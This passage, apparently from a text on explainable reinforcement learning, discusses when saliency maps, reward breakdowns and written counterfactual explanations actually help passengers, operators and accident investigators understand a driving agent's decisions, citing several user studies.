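Among these studies of agents, Iyer and colleagues' matching task comes closest to testing whether people notice a wrong map. In half of the trials, the map belonged to another clip, and people answered incorrectly in 39% of all trials. An unfaithful map would be harder to detect, because its highlights would fall on objects that are in the scene.

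### What a map needs beside it

Suppose a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian and a passenger asks why. The agent's predicted rewards might be:

| Kind of reward | Brake | Continue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Making progress | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −3 | −6 | +3 |

Removing the pedestrian in a simulator raises the collision component for continuing from −6 to −1 and leaves everything else the same. Continuing now totals −1, compared with −3 for braking, so the car drives on.

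An object map of the value of braking would be dark over the pedestrian, because that value is −3 with or without them. A map of the difference between braking and continuing would highlight the pedestrian with a score of 5. As with the chess moves, the label has to name the action and the alternative, or readers will take the first map as evidence that the car didn't respond to the pedestrian.

The reward components show something neither map does, that the car gave up some progress to avoid a collision, which is closer to what the passenger wanted to know. An agent with a single Q-value has no such breakdown to display, and the components are exact only if the developers trained the agent to learn them separately, as Anderson and colleagues did.

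Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to supply one by training extra networks beside the agent, one for each source of reward. A program uses them to compare the agent's path with one that the user suggests and writes a short explanation, for example that going down would pass close to dangerous blue obstacles. The researchers tested this on 81 people, who predicted the agent's route in a simple grid world:

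| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Written comparison of the two paths | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's state values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

The heat map in this study shows how good each position is for the agent, whereas a saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the agent's output. Only the difference between the written comparison and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the study couldn't reliably detect smaller differences. But 37% of the people who saw the heat map said it wasn't useful, and nobody said that about the written comparison.

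An explanation like this can also be wrong, and a clear sentence is just as easy to trust too much as a bright region. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues used the extra networks to predict the agent's own actions in the grid world, the simpler of two methods was right 72% of the time. The networks did better when a reward had a strong influence.

The pedestrian example also included a counterfactual test, which makes the explanation reliable because somebody can check whether the car would have continued if the pedestrian hadn't been there. A blur map supports only a narrower claim, such as "blurring this area changed the agent's preference for braking over continuing". That sentence would be a more accurate caption than one about where the car was looking.

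### Users, operators and investigators

A passenger or customer usually needs the written explanation more than the map. They can't test whether a highlighted region affected the agent's decision, and the studies give little reason to think that the highlight would help them predict what the agent does next. Once developers have confirmed by experiment that the car braked because of a pedestrian, they can outline that pedestrian in the image to show which one they mean.

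An operator has to decide whether to step in, often within seconds. Müller found that when people had to judge the image themselves, saliency maps helped only if the system was right, while in tasks about the system they were usually more helpful if it was wrong. The operator doesn't know in advance whether the system is right. Older research on visual inspection, which Müller also discusses, found that highlighting helps people find a target when it is correct but makes them miss things when it isn't. A display might therefore reasonably mark an object that the operator should look at, provided that its developers have measured how often it marks the wrong one. Such a display would be a warning system, so it would need to be accurate about the road but wouldn't need to show what the network used to make its decision.

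A continuously changing heat map is a poor choice for this job. The participants in the strategy game ran out of time even though they had minutes for each decision. Both Anderson and colleagues and Huber and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request, which would at least hide the map when the operator doesn't want it.

Investigators can make the best use of saliency maps because they have time to test them. After an accident, a map may highlight a reflection or a road sign that nobody had considered. In Müller's review, the evidence that saliency maps help people is most consistent for finding unexpected cues like these. The investigator can then remove the reflection in a simulator and run the agent again. This requires the company to keep the exact images the agent received, the version of the network and any memory the agent carried over from earlier frames.

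The choice of frames needs as much care as the choice of map, because in Huber and colleagues' study the frames affected people's understanding more than the maps did. Frames in which the agent strongly preferred one action will show important decisions, but they may leave out moments when it had no clear preference, which could matter just as much in an accident. An investigator should fix a rule for choosing frames before looking at the maps, and include some ordinary driving for comparison. Otherwise, the investigator could easily stop at the first suspicious highlight. Müller describes AI developers who stopped looking for further faults once a few examples seemed to explain the problem.

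Anyone who builds explanations for these groups should measure whether people reach the right answer separately from whether they like the explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes such a study for people without AI expertise, with separate hypotheses about whether they can recognise the causes of an agent's failures, how satisfied they are, how much they trust the agent and how much mental effort they need. The researchers hope for higher trust, which would be good only if the agent is trustworthy.

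### When to leave the map out

Developers shouldn't present a map as the explanation of an action if it fails the randomisation test on the network's output layer, if it looks the same for every action, or if a counterfactual test contradicts it. They also shouldn't use a map of the state value to answer a question about an action, even if that map is accurate.

Sometimes nobody can test a saliency map, for example because the scene can't be reconstructed. An investigator can still use the map as a lead and label it as untested. It is much riskier to show it to a court, a customer or an injured person as the reason for the decision, because people readily fill in reasons that the map doesn't show.

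Developers should base any rule about showing saliency maps on the method and the purpose, not on how each map looks. If a company withholds only the maps with odd highlights, its customers will see an agent that always seems to respond to the right things, even when it doesn't.
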